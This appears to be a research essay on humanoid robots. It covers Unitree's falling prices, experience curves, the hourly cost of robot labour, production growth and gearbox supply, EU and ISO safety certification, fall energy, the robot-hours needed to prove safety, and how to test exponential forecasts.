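Over the two years, the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 427,000 yuan, while the production cost fell by only 12,000. Almost all of the price cut came out of Unitree's profit on each robot, and that can't continue for long. Selling the robots at cost would lower the average price by another 63%, or less than one and a half halvings. From 2024 to 2025, the production cost fell 24% and the price fell 36%, a rate that would halve the price every 18 or 19 months.

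Part of that 24% reflects smaller robots. Unitree released the mid-sized G1 in May 2024, and it soon outsold the H1. In July 2025 Unitree added the R1, which starts at 39,900 yuan but weighs only 25 kilograms, can lift three kilograms and runs for about an hour on a charge. *Unitree Leads Price War as Robotics Industry Eyes Mass Adoption* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes an even cheaper rival, a 94-centimetre robot for education and companionship that starts at 9,998 yuan (about $1,400). Full-size robots still cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Jiang Qingsong, a partner at AgiBot, said the cost of robots for factories and households "has not actually decreased".

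The fairest way to compare prices is to follow one model over time. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that the price of Unitree's G1 fell from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, a rate that halves the price every 14 to 21 months. But the price of the basic version in China fell much less, from 99,000 yuan at launch to 85,000 in early 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. The larger fall presumably applies to better-equipped versions sold abroad.

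The G1 has also improved since 2024, so a price index that ignored quality would understate the progress. Early units could hold two or three kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, and then had to cool down for about half an hour. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the G1 can now carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes.

Unitree's robot dogs have a longer record, and they show that the price of the cheapest model can exaggerate how fast prices are falling. The company's entry-level price fell from $45,000 in 2018 to $1,600 for the Go2 Air, which came out in 2023. But the average price customers paid fell far more slowly, from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, it would halve about every six years. The 2025 figure comes from KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*. The average probably understates the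 fall for any given model, because Unitree was selling more large dogs for industrial inspection.

A robot fit for warehouse work costs about $120,000, much more than Unitree's average humanoid, according to JPMorgan analysts cited in The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*. Musk has set a distant target of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus. To fall from $120,000 to $25,000, the middle of that range, the price would have to halve between two and three times. That would take two and a half years at the rate Unitree's average price has fallen, and more than ten at the rate for Righetti's research robots.

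### The experience curve

Prices can keep falling only if production gets cheaper. The usual way to forecast this is with an experience curve:

C = C0 · (n/n0)^(−b)

Here C0 is the unit cost when a manufacturer has made n0 units in total, and C is the cost after n units. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a share r, then

b = −log2(1 − r)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, b is 0.32, and the cost halves after 1/b, or about 3.1, doublings. Cumulative output is then 8.6 times what it was at the start. The figure of 3.1 is near the middle of Forethought's guess of one to five doublings.

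Like the scaling laws for data, this formula does not include time. If output grows exponentially for long enough, cumulative output doubles at the same rate as output. With a saving of 20% per doubling, the cost then halves every 3.1 doublings, which takes 19 months if output doubles every six months and 25 years if it doubles every eight years.

Unitree's figures allow a rough check. Its cumulative humanoid sales rose from 415 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, almost four doublings. A 20% saving per doubling would have cut the cost by 57%. The cost actually fell by 24%, or about 7% per doubling, and part of that fall came from smaller robots.

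One year is too short to settle the question, and the calculation is probably too pessimistic. Unitree's humanoids share many parts with its dogs, and it sold 33,294 dogs between 2023 and 2025. The company therefore had a lot of experience with those parts before it made its first humanoid, and the parts' cumulative output doubled fewer times in 2025 than the humanoids' did. Unitree also still does most of its assembly by hand, so its machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan (about $1.6 million) at the end of 2025. If demand justified automated production lines, they might bring savings that four doublings of output, mostly assembled by hand, did not.

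Robots have also benefited from experience in other industries. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) credits smartphones with cheap cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters with strong motors and battery cells, and smart appliances with $3 processors that can control a motor. A robot maker that switches to such parts gets decades of savings at once. After that, the parts get cheaper only as fast as the phone and scooter industries reduce their costs, since robots are too small a market to affect the pace.

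Unitree also saves money in ways that don't depend on volume. It builds most components itself, which ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) identifies as its main strategy for cutting costs. Understanding AI adds that the Go2 uses the same motor throughout, that some parts are low quality, and that the Chinese government supports the company with tax credits and large purchases. American buyers may not benefit from these savings in the future. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission restricted imports of new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds, which could keep Unitree's future models out of the United States, according to The Robot Report.

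### Why motors can't shrink like transistors

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks rejects the assumption behind many price forecasts that robots will get cheaper the way computers did. He explains that computing became cheaper because engineers could keep shrinking the circuits. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing, so it works with far fewer electrons than early chips used. Engineers halved the number of electrons about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of about four million.

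Robots can shrink only so far, because the boxes they lift don't get any lighter. Brooks guesses that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be to move what a person moves. Shrinking them would then cut the price by a factor of four at most, or two halvings. If Unitree's average price kept to its trend, it would fall that far in 26 months. Brooks concludes that robot labor will never cost "pennies per hour".

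The argument is persuasive about size but weaker about price, because raw material makes up little of a humanoid's cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the G1's parts cost $8,976. The Chinese carmaker BYD sells a small electric car in China for less than that, though the car contains many times as much metal. Most of the G1's cost must therefore come from turning metal into precise motors and gearboxes, which manufacturers can make cheaper without shrinking the robot. The robot also sells for $27,300, about three times the cost of its parts, and competition could remove much of that difference without any engineering.

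Righetti's example supports the same conclusion, since the price of a comparable humanoid fell twentyfold in 20 years while the weight of the objects it had to lift stayed the same. Brooks is right that prices have a floor, since nobody can build a robot for less than the price of its copper and steel. But today's prices seem to be far more than four times that floor, so they could fall exponentially for years before it mattered.

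### What an hour of robot work costs

The purchase price is only one part of the cost per useful hour. To compare a robot with a person, an owner also needs to know how fast it works:

K = ((P + I)/H + R + w/m)/v

K is the cost of having a robot do as much work as a person does in an hour. P is the purchase price, I the cost of installation, and H the number of hours the robot works before it wears out. R is the hourly cost of repairs, w the supervisor's hourly wage, m the number of robots one supervisor watches, and v the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

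Installing a robot can cost more than buying it. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots. The other $80 mostly pays for systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment.

Suppose a company buys JPMorgan's $120,000 robot and McKinsey's ratio applies, so installation costs $480,000. The robot works 4,000 hours a year for five years, at half a person's speed. Repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, and one supervisor on $30 an hour watches five robots. Each hour of operation costs $6 for the purchase, $3 for repairs, $24 for installation and $6 for supervision.

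| Assumptions | Cost per hour of operation | Cost per hour of a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $39 | $78 |
| Supervisor watches ten robots | $36 | $72 |
| Robot and repairs cost half as much | $34.50 | $69 |
| Installation costs half as much | $27 | $54 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $39 | $39 |
| No installation cost | $15 | $30 |

Halving the price of the robot saves only 12%. Even if the robot and its spare parts were free, the company would still pay $60 for as much work as a person does in an hour. Doubling the robot's speed saves more than free hardware would, and much of the speedup could come from better software.

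The example probably overstates the cost of installation, because McKinsey's estimate describes the robots that companies install today, many of which are heavy and fast. A light humanoid might need fewer barriers, and Jacobs notes that humanoids could in theory avoid some of the expense. That saving is one of the best economic arguments for humanoids, if someone can show that they are safe to work beside. But five years is a long life for a robot whose hands may last only a few months. If the whole machine wore out in one year, the purchase would cost $30 an hour instead of $6.

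Knuhtsen and colleagues think the G1 can already compete with people at one job, carrying light bins from mobile robots to a conveyor belt. They assume that a person operates the robot remotely all the time, that it lasts two years and works two shifts a day, and that a service contract costs 15% of its price each year. Because it has to stop and cool down, it works only 50% to 67% of the time. They still estimate that it costs less than $30 an hour, their figure for human labor.

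If the robot worked for 60% of two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, it would work 4,800 hours in its life. The purchase would cost about $5.70 an hour and the service contract $1.70, leaving about $22 for the remote operator and everything else. Whether the job is profitable therefore depends on the operator's wage. Some delivery companies already have workers in low-wage countries watch small fleets of vehicles, according to the Hindustan Times article. The job also suits a slow robot, because a person doing it would spend much of the time waiting for the next bin.

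A much cheaper G1 would make little difference to the hourly cost of this job. If Unitree sold the robot for the cost of its parts, the purchase price would still come to almost $2 an hour, and the operator's wage would be the same. If the robot lasted 20,000 working hours, that price would come to 45 cents an hour. Brooks may therefore be right that robot labor won't cost pennies, at least until robots need almost no supervision, even if he is wrong about how cheap the machine can get.

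Humanoids compete with specialized robots as well as with people. Gartner (2026), a research firm, finds that humanoids cost several times as much as robots built for particular warehouse tasks, get less done, and spend more time out of service. In homes, one of the few published prices is from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that charges $60 an hour to send a humanoid to clean. Asimov sends a person at prices starting at $10 an hour, although it partly offsets the lower price by collecting training data.

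### Why humanoid output is doubling so fast

Cheaper robots matter more if manufacturers can make enough of them. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type the world had made in 2025, and how fast output had grown since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
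| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Epoch AI calls the trend anomalous and doesn't expect it to last, for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, where demand is limited, so the trend is weak evidence of demand for robots that do productive work. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree shipped at most about 250 humanoids for productive work in 2025, or fewer than one in twenty of those it sold.

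Growth may already be slowing. In early June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that Unitree might ship its 10,000th humanoid within weeks. Unitree would then have shipped about 4,400 in roughly the first half of the year. That annual rate would be about 70% higher than in 2025, when shipments rose thirteenfold. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports that Unitree's profit fell by more than half in the first quarter as growth slowed. Fortune (2026) reports that HSBC analysts wrote in July that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to last another year or two unless the robots' AI improved significantly.

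Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence of fast growth. Humanoid makers have grown faster than makers of many other products did at a similar stage, without much automation or a mature supply chain. Epoch AI considers quadrupeds a better guide because customers buy them for inspection and security work. Robot arms show that growth can slow later on, even for a useful product. Factories were already buying them in large numbers in the 1990s, and output now takes eight years to double.

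### If everyone wanted one

Epoch AI also asks what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. It looked for past shocks that had sharply increased demand for a complicated product. US fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the cases most like robotics, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar shock would cut the doubling time for quadrupeds from 10 months to between five and eight months, and for arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months.

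These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the sample, so companies might invest much more. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and governments are unlikely to do the same for robots that do housework. Money also couldn't remove every delay. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending in wartime.

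The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited funding. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting a car factory takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them. Those numbers are modest for the car industry, so labor probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

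### Enough gearboxes for half a million humanoids

Most parts wouldn't be an obstacle either. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Precision reducers are much scarcer. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, which bear heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, common in the elbows. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids.

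That is about 30 times 2025's output. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in two and a half years. The practical limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that all the world's reducers go into humanoids, with none left for factory arms. More dexterous hands could also triple the number of reducers in each robot.

Reducer makers can expand because their parts need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Based on current plans, Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which is a doubling only every two years. If reducers became the bottleneck, humanoid output could grow no faster than that. With costs falling 20% per doubling, the cost of a humanoid would then take more than six years to halve.

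Robot makers can also design around the shortage. Unitree uses strong motors with simple, low-ratio gearboxes, which many suppliers can cut on ordinary machines. Strain-wave gears, by contrast, take about 13 steps to make, including hours of heat treatment so that the metal can flex, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The Chinese supplier Leaderdrive has worked on them for over 20 years, but many in the industry still consider its gears less reliable than those of the Japanese market leader. Unitree's choice made its early humanoids overheat, but it means a shortage of precision reducers wouldn't necessarily stop the company from growing. Other parts would run short at not much higher output, though. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, are enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

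Epoch AI combines these delays in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. By then, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. At a steady 10 million a year, the world would need a century to make a billion robots, the number that Todd thought converted car factories could reach within five years. The scenario mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

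### Improving robots after they are sold

A software company with a better model can give it to millions of users the same day, but a robot maker that designs a better elbow has to build a new robot for every customer who wants one.

Robot makers can reply that they only have to build the body once. A washing machine is never better than on the day it leaves the factory, whereas a robot can download a new model and learn to fold shirts in its second year. The total work done by a fleet is the number of robots multiplied by the useful work each one does, so two exponential trends would combine:

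1/T = 1/A + 1/B

Here A is the doubling time of the fleet, B the doubling time of the work per robot, and T the doubling time of total work. If the fleet doubled every 10 months and updates doubled each robot's useful work every 20 months, total work would double every 6.7 months. The first good update could have an even larger effect, because thousands of humanoids now dance at exhibitions or sit in laboratories, and some of them could start useful work.

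Work per robot can't keep doubling for long, however. A robot that works 12 hours a day can at most double its hours, and its motors limit how fast it can safely move. After that, software updates can still make its work more valuable by enabling it to do harder jobs, but only those its body can handle. When Unitree added active cooling around the G1's pelvis in October 2025, only new robots got it. A software update can't add a fan to the older ones or make an R1 strong enough to lift more than three kilograms.

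How quickly better hardware spreads depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If cumulative output doubles every 10 months, half of all the robots ever made are less than 10 months old, and better hardware spreads almost as fast as factories can produce it. If it doubles every eight years, as the output of robot arms does, half of them could be more than eight years old. A manufacturer in a slow-growing market would depend heavily on software updates, and would have to make each new AI model work on a body its engineers designed long before.

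## Proving that a learning robot is safe

Before a robot maker sends a new AI model to thousands of robots, it has to be confident that none of them will hurt anyone. This is fairly easy for a robot behind a fence. For one that hands tools to a mechanic or helps an old man out of the bath, the maker has to show that it will almost never hit, crush or fall on a person, even when the model makes a mistake.

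### Who decides

In most cases the manufacturer decides whether a robot is safe, by following rules set by others. In the European Union, the main rules from 20 January 2027 will be those of the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to identify each hazard and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. They must then design the hazard out if they can, add guards or other protection if they can't, and warn users about any remaining danger, in that order. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and any ways they expect a learning machine's behavior to change after they sell it.

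A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" has to stay within its defined task and permitted space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These rules suit a warehouse robot better than a general-purpose home robot. If the owner can ask for anything from chopping onions to bathing the dog, the manufacturer will struggle to define the robot's task or list its hazards.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of products that need an outside assessor, including safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. A learned vision system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close could fall into this category. AI that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not perform a safety function, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of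 Impact* (2026). The UK government expects few machines to meet the threshold for high-risk AI at present.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only robots that keep learning at work, or also those whose models finished learning before they left the factory. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU will add detailed requirements for high-risk AI by August 2028, and that machinery standards for AI are not yet available. Manufacturers therefore have to meet the general safety requirements in January 2027, before the details for AI are settled.

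Much of the technical detail comes from standards written by committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that standards are not law, but companies must follow them when customers or regulators demand certification.

| Rules | What they cover | Status |
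|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, away from the public | Revised in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition current; final draft of a new edition awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026; publication planned for about May 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

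The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report, and incorporated a separate document on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. The part on robots themselves treats an arm as an incomplete machine, presumably because the danger depends on what the arm holds and where it stands. An arm holding a knife is more dangerous than the same arm holding a sponge, so whoever installs it has to assess the whole workplace.

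None of the existing standards fully covers a robot that walks around a factory. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap, but only for workplaces that keep the public out.

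More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and Franklin calls their 36-month schedule fast for one. If robots improved at the rate of METR's long-run software trend, they would become about 35 times as capable in that time. The committee would then be writing rules for robots very different from those it can examine now.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

Pressing the emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts the power to its motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop.

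Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Manufacturers told reporters they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work close to people yet. In one recent mishap, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China.

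Under the EU rules, an emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. A heavy biped that collapses without power seems unlikely to meet these requirements in a crowded room. But the law allows an emergency stop to trigger a protective movement, so a robot could kneel before it cuts its own power. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

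A robot can't make itself safe by kneeling if a knee has just failed. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80-kilogram humanoid will then try to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. This might protect somebody standing a metre away, but not a patient leaning on the robot.

Brooks also warns that walking humanoids can hurt people when they fall. Human legs have springy tendons that store energy from one step to the next, but most humanoids have stiff legs and stay upright by using powerful motors to push against the ground. If the robot falls, its legs can swing freely with the energy from those motors and hit whatever is nearby. Brooks was too close to Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility, when it fell a few years ago, and he now advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect anyone to certify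 such robots for shared spaces until somebody invents a safer way for them to walk.

Small humanoids seem much safer, but Brooks argues that this is misleading because energy grows with the cube of a robot's size. If every length doubles, the robot becomes eight times as heavy, and he concludes that it needs eight times the energy. This is correct for a leg that swings at the same speed, since its kinetic energy then depends only on its mass. For a fall, however, the exponent should be four. The energy released is

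E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, and h the distance its center of mass drops. Multiplying every length by s multiplies the mass by s³ and the drop by s, so the energy grows by s⁴. A robot twice as tall therefore releases 16 times as much energy, and one 50% taller releases about five times as much, compared with 3.4 times by Brooks's calculation.

Standing safely beside a small humanoid is little evidence that it is safe to stand beside a large one, because a larger robot releases much more energy when it falls. If the centre of mass of an 80-kilogram robot drops by 90 centimetres, the fall releases about 700 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from seven metres. A half-size copy would weigh 10 kilograms and release 44 joules. Only part of this energy would reach a person, and real robots aren't exact scaled copies of one another. A manufacturer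 can use lighter materials in a bigger robot, but Brooks notes that the bigger robot may also need proportionally thicker legs, because the strength of a leg grows only with the square of its size.

### How many hours would prove it

A robot also has to be safe while it is upright and working, and serious accidents should be so rare that ordinary trials reveal little about them. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below λ per mile takes about 3/λ miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to match American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars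 driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, because somebody would probably die in a crash before it finished. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time. If one person died during the trial, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not prove that the cars were safe before the public used them.

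Waymo's driverless cars had covered almost RAND's distance by June 2026, but they drove most of it after they had started carrying passengers. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful statistics sooner.

The same formula applies to robots that work near people. If a company ran 1,000 robots day and night, it would need these trials to show, with 95% confidence, that they seriously injure people no more often than a given rate:

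| Rate to show | Robot-hours without a serious injury | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12 days |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| One per 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years |

Proving each tenfold gain in safety requires ten times as much evidence. The trial also has to resemble the real job, because testing a robot for a million hours behind a fence provides little evidence of how it will behave when a toddler grabs its leg.

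A new model may force the company to start collecting safety evidence again, so more frequent updates leave less evidence about each version. Suppose those 1,000 robots receive a new model every three months. Each version works for about 2.2 million hours, so the company can show at best that it injures people less than once every 730,000 hours. With monthly updates, the company can show at best that each version injures people less than once every 240,000 hours or so.

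Evidence from the old version still has some value, since two versions may behave alike in most situations. But retraining a neural network can change its behavior in situations that nobody meant to affect, so it is hard to know how much of that evidence still applies. EU law doesn't treat every update as a new machine. It limits the term "substantial modification" to changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create or increase a risk serious enough to require new protective measures. Planned updates may therefore fall outside that category, although Intertek warns that manufacturers still have to consider how AI updates affect compliance.

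### Evidence that doesn't take millions of hours

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with other methods. GlobalSpec lists these as accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modeling, scenario tests and pilot studies. Scenario tests save time by skipping the hours in which nothing dangerous happens.

Suppose a child runs in front of a home robot once every 1,000 hours, and the manufacturer wants these encounters to cause fewer than one injury per million hours. The robot then has to avoid injuring the child in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the manufacturer could show this with 3,000 successful trials using a child-sized dummy. At two minutes each, the trials would take 100 hours instead of three million. But this works only for dangers somebody has thought of, and only if the dummy moves much as a child would.

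Simulation puts nobody at risk. It is good at finding failures, because engineers can check a dangerous case from the simulation by repeating it on a real robot. It is less good at proving that failures are rare, because simulations differ from the real world (the sim-to-real gap).

A more promising approach is to make the robot's safety depend as little as possible on the learned model. Engineers can add a separate system that monitors the robot's surroundings and slows or stops it when somebody comes too close. Mantis Robotics (2026) sells an arm with such a system. The arm can move at up to ten metres a second without a fence, and a Finnish certification company approved it under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems. Its safety functions meet a reliability level that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate the rate of dangerous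 failures largely from component failure rates and the system's ability to detect its own faults, without running the whole robot for three million hours.

The separate system also makes it easier to update the model. Suppose the learned model makes a dangerous movement at most once every 100 hours, and the safety system misses one in 10,000 of those movements. If the two fail independently, somebody is in danger at most once every million hours. The company has to test the safety system thoroughly only once, perhaps with 30,000 automated trials. Each new model then needs only about 300 hours of testing without a dangerous movement, which a hundred robots could finish in three hours.

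The weak point of a separate safety system is that it may not be fully independent of the learned model. If both use the same camera, glare could make both fail at once. Amit Goel of NVIDIA, which announced a safety system for humanoids in 2026, told reporters that the "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and share more context. That could prevent unnecessary stops, but the more the safety system relies on the learned model's interpretation of the scene, the more mistakes the two will share. A new model might also move in ways that nobody tested the safety system against. A system designed to prevent collisions also wouldn't stop a home robot from serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy.

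Walking robots benefit least from this approach, because the safety system can't simply stop them. It has to keep the robot balanced or lower it gently to the ground, which may require a controller almost as complicated as the one it checks. A robot on a wide wheeled base can stop where it is. Brooks expects wheels to replace legs on many humanoids for this reason, although his own company makes wheeled robots. He says even those have difficulty getting safety approval. Making a robot lighter also helps, since halving its weight halves the energy of a fall from the same height. But a robot as light as Unitree's R1 is too weak to do much work in a warehouse.

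The simplest way to keep people safe from a learning robot is to fence it off. Agility's Digit humanoids already work inside a Plexiglas enclosure at a car-parts factory. A commenter on Brooks's post who appears to work at Agility argued that this makes humanoids no different from other industrial robots in the short term. The commenter expected Digit to be safe enough to leave its enclosure in industrial workplaces within 24 months and called that timeline conservative, but Brooks was not convinced. Fences make installation more expensive. They also remove much of the reason for a human shape, since a robot that never shares space with people could often be a simpler machine.

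Companies can combine these methods by releasing robots in stages. A robot might start behind a fence, then work around staff trained to stop it, and enter homes only after building a good safety record with them. Each stage produces some evidence for the next, at lower risk than sending an untested robot straight into a home. But the last stage always includes situations the earlier ones didn't, such as working near small children and people who are unsteady on their feet.

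### A delay or a slower curve

Certification could delay robots without slowing their growth afterwards. Suppose the number of robots working beside people would double every year, but everyone has to wait two years for a standard. At any later date there will be a quarter as many robots as there would have been without the wait, but the number will still double every year.

Requiring approval for each new version can lengthen the doubling time. If a company takes 12 months to develop a robot that is twice as capable, then waits six months for approval before starting on the next, capability doubles every 18 months. If the company develops the next version during the wait, each version still arrives six months late, but the doubling time stays at 12 months. It can't do that if developing the next version requires data from the current one working near people.

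The test time needed to prove a failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate, which can slow growth more severely. With a fixed number of test robots, if proving one failure rate takes a year, proving a rate ten times lower takes ten years, and a hundred times lower takes a century. If a company's total robot-hours instead double every ten months, each tenfold reduction takes about 33 months to prove. The safety the company can prove from its robots' record then grows exponentially, but only as fast as the robot-hours do, however quickly the AI improves.

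This limit matters less if regulators set a fixed standard, because a robot that meets it needs no further testing until its model changes. But regulators may change the standard. At one serious injury per million hours, 1,000 robots working 4,000 hours a year would injure about four people annually, while a million robots would injure 4,000. The public might accept four injuries a year but demand a much lower rate after seeing 4,000. Regulators can also react to particular incidents, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways despite the cars' low average injury rate.

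So far, unfinished safety standards have not stopped manufacturers from building humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and that an official expected over 100,000 for the year. Epoch AI estimated that the whole world made 16,000 in 2025. But production is a poor measure of what certification prevents, because a robot can dance on a stage or collect data in a laboratory without meeting the standard for working beside a nurse. EU law also lets companies display noncompliant machines at trade fairs, as long as they put up a sign saying so and protect visitors.

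Certification will probably delay robots that work behind fences or have a reliable separate safety system, but not slow their growth afterward, since their makers can improve the learned model without proving everything again. It is more likely to slow the growth of legged robots in homes. If a heavy robot depends on its learned model to avoid falling on somebody, its maker has to reassess its safety after each major update. A company that wants to update monthly may then have to choose between a better model and one with a longer safety record.

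## How to test a forecast of robot progress

Robots may improve exponentially for years before a safety rule or a shortage of gearboxes slows their progress. Past data can therefore fit an exponential almost perfectly just before the slowdown.

### Exponential growth and growth with a ceiling

The logistic curve is the simplest model of growth that slows down. It starts out almost exponential, bends, and levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is K and the curve reaches half of it at time t0, its value at time t is

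L = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where r sets how fast it grows. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and L is almost equal to

E = K · e^(r(t − t0))

which is an ordinary exponential. Dividing L by E gives 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t0))), which equals 1 − L/K. The gap between the two curves, as a share of the exponential, is therefore

(E − L)/E = L/K

A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is exactly 10% below the exponential it started on. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every six months:

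| Months | Logistic curve, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 14 | 5% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 21 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 30 | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 59 | 90% | 900% | 90% |

A gap of 10% is too small to see in most robot data. If a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, the standard error is five percentage points, which is 10% of the result, and many robot studies make far fewer attempts. Fitting a new exponential to the data makes the bend even harder to see, because the fitted curve adjusts to follow it. Yet extrapolating the exponential from month 21 would give a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two at month 40 and ten at month 59.

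Early data don't help sceptics much either. A logistic curve fits the first few points about equally well whether its ceiling is ten or a thousand times today's level, so sceptics have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many gearboxes the world can make.

### Predicting results the curve has not seen

A better test is to hide some of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboJEPA* with world models of 22 million to eight billion parameters, which they trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. To control a robot, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and picks the one that should end closest to a photograph of the goal.

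The team measured each model's error in predicting nine steps ahead in scenes it had never seen. Using only models with up to two billion parameters, they fitted four formulas that relate this error to training compute, C. One was the usual power law with a floor:

L = F + A · C^α

Another let the exponent itself change as compute grew:

L = F + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

They then compared each formula's predictions with the results of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. On recordings from a real robot arm, the power law missed by 0.0020 and the formula with the changing exponent by 0.0006. In simulated kitchens, they missed by 0.0037 and 0.0014. The other two formulas also did worse than the one with the changing exponent in both settings, so the team adopted it as their scaling law.

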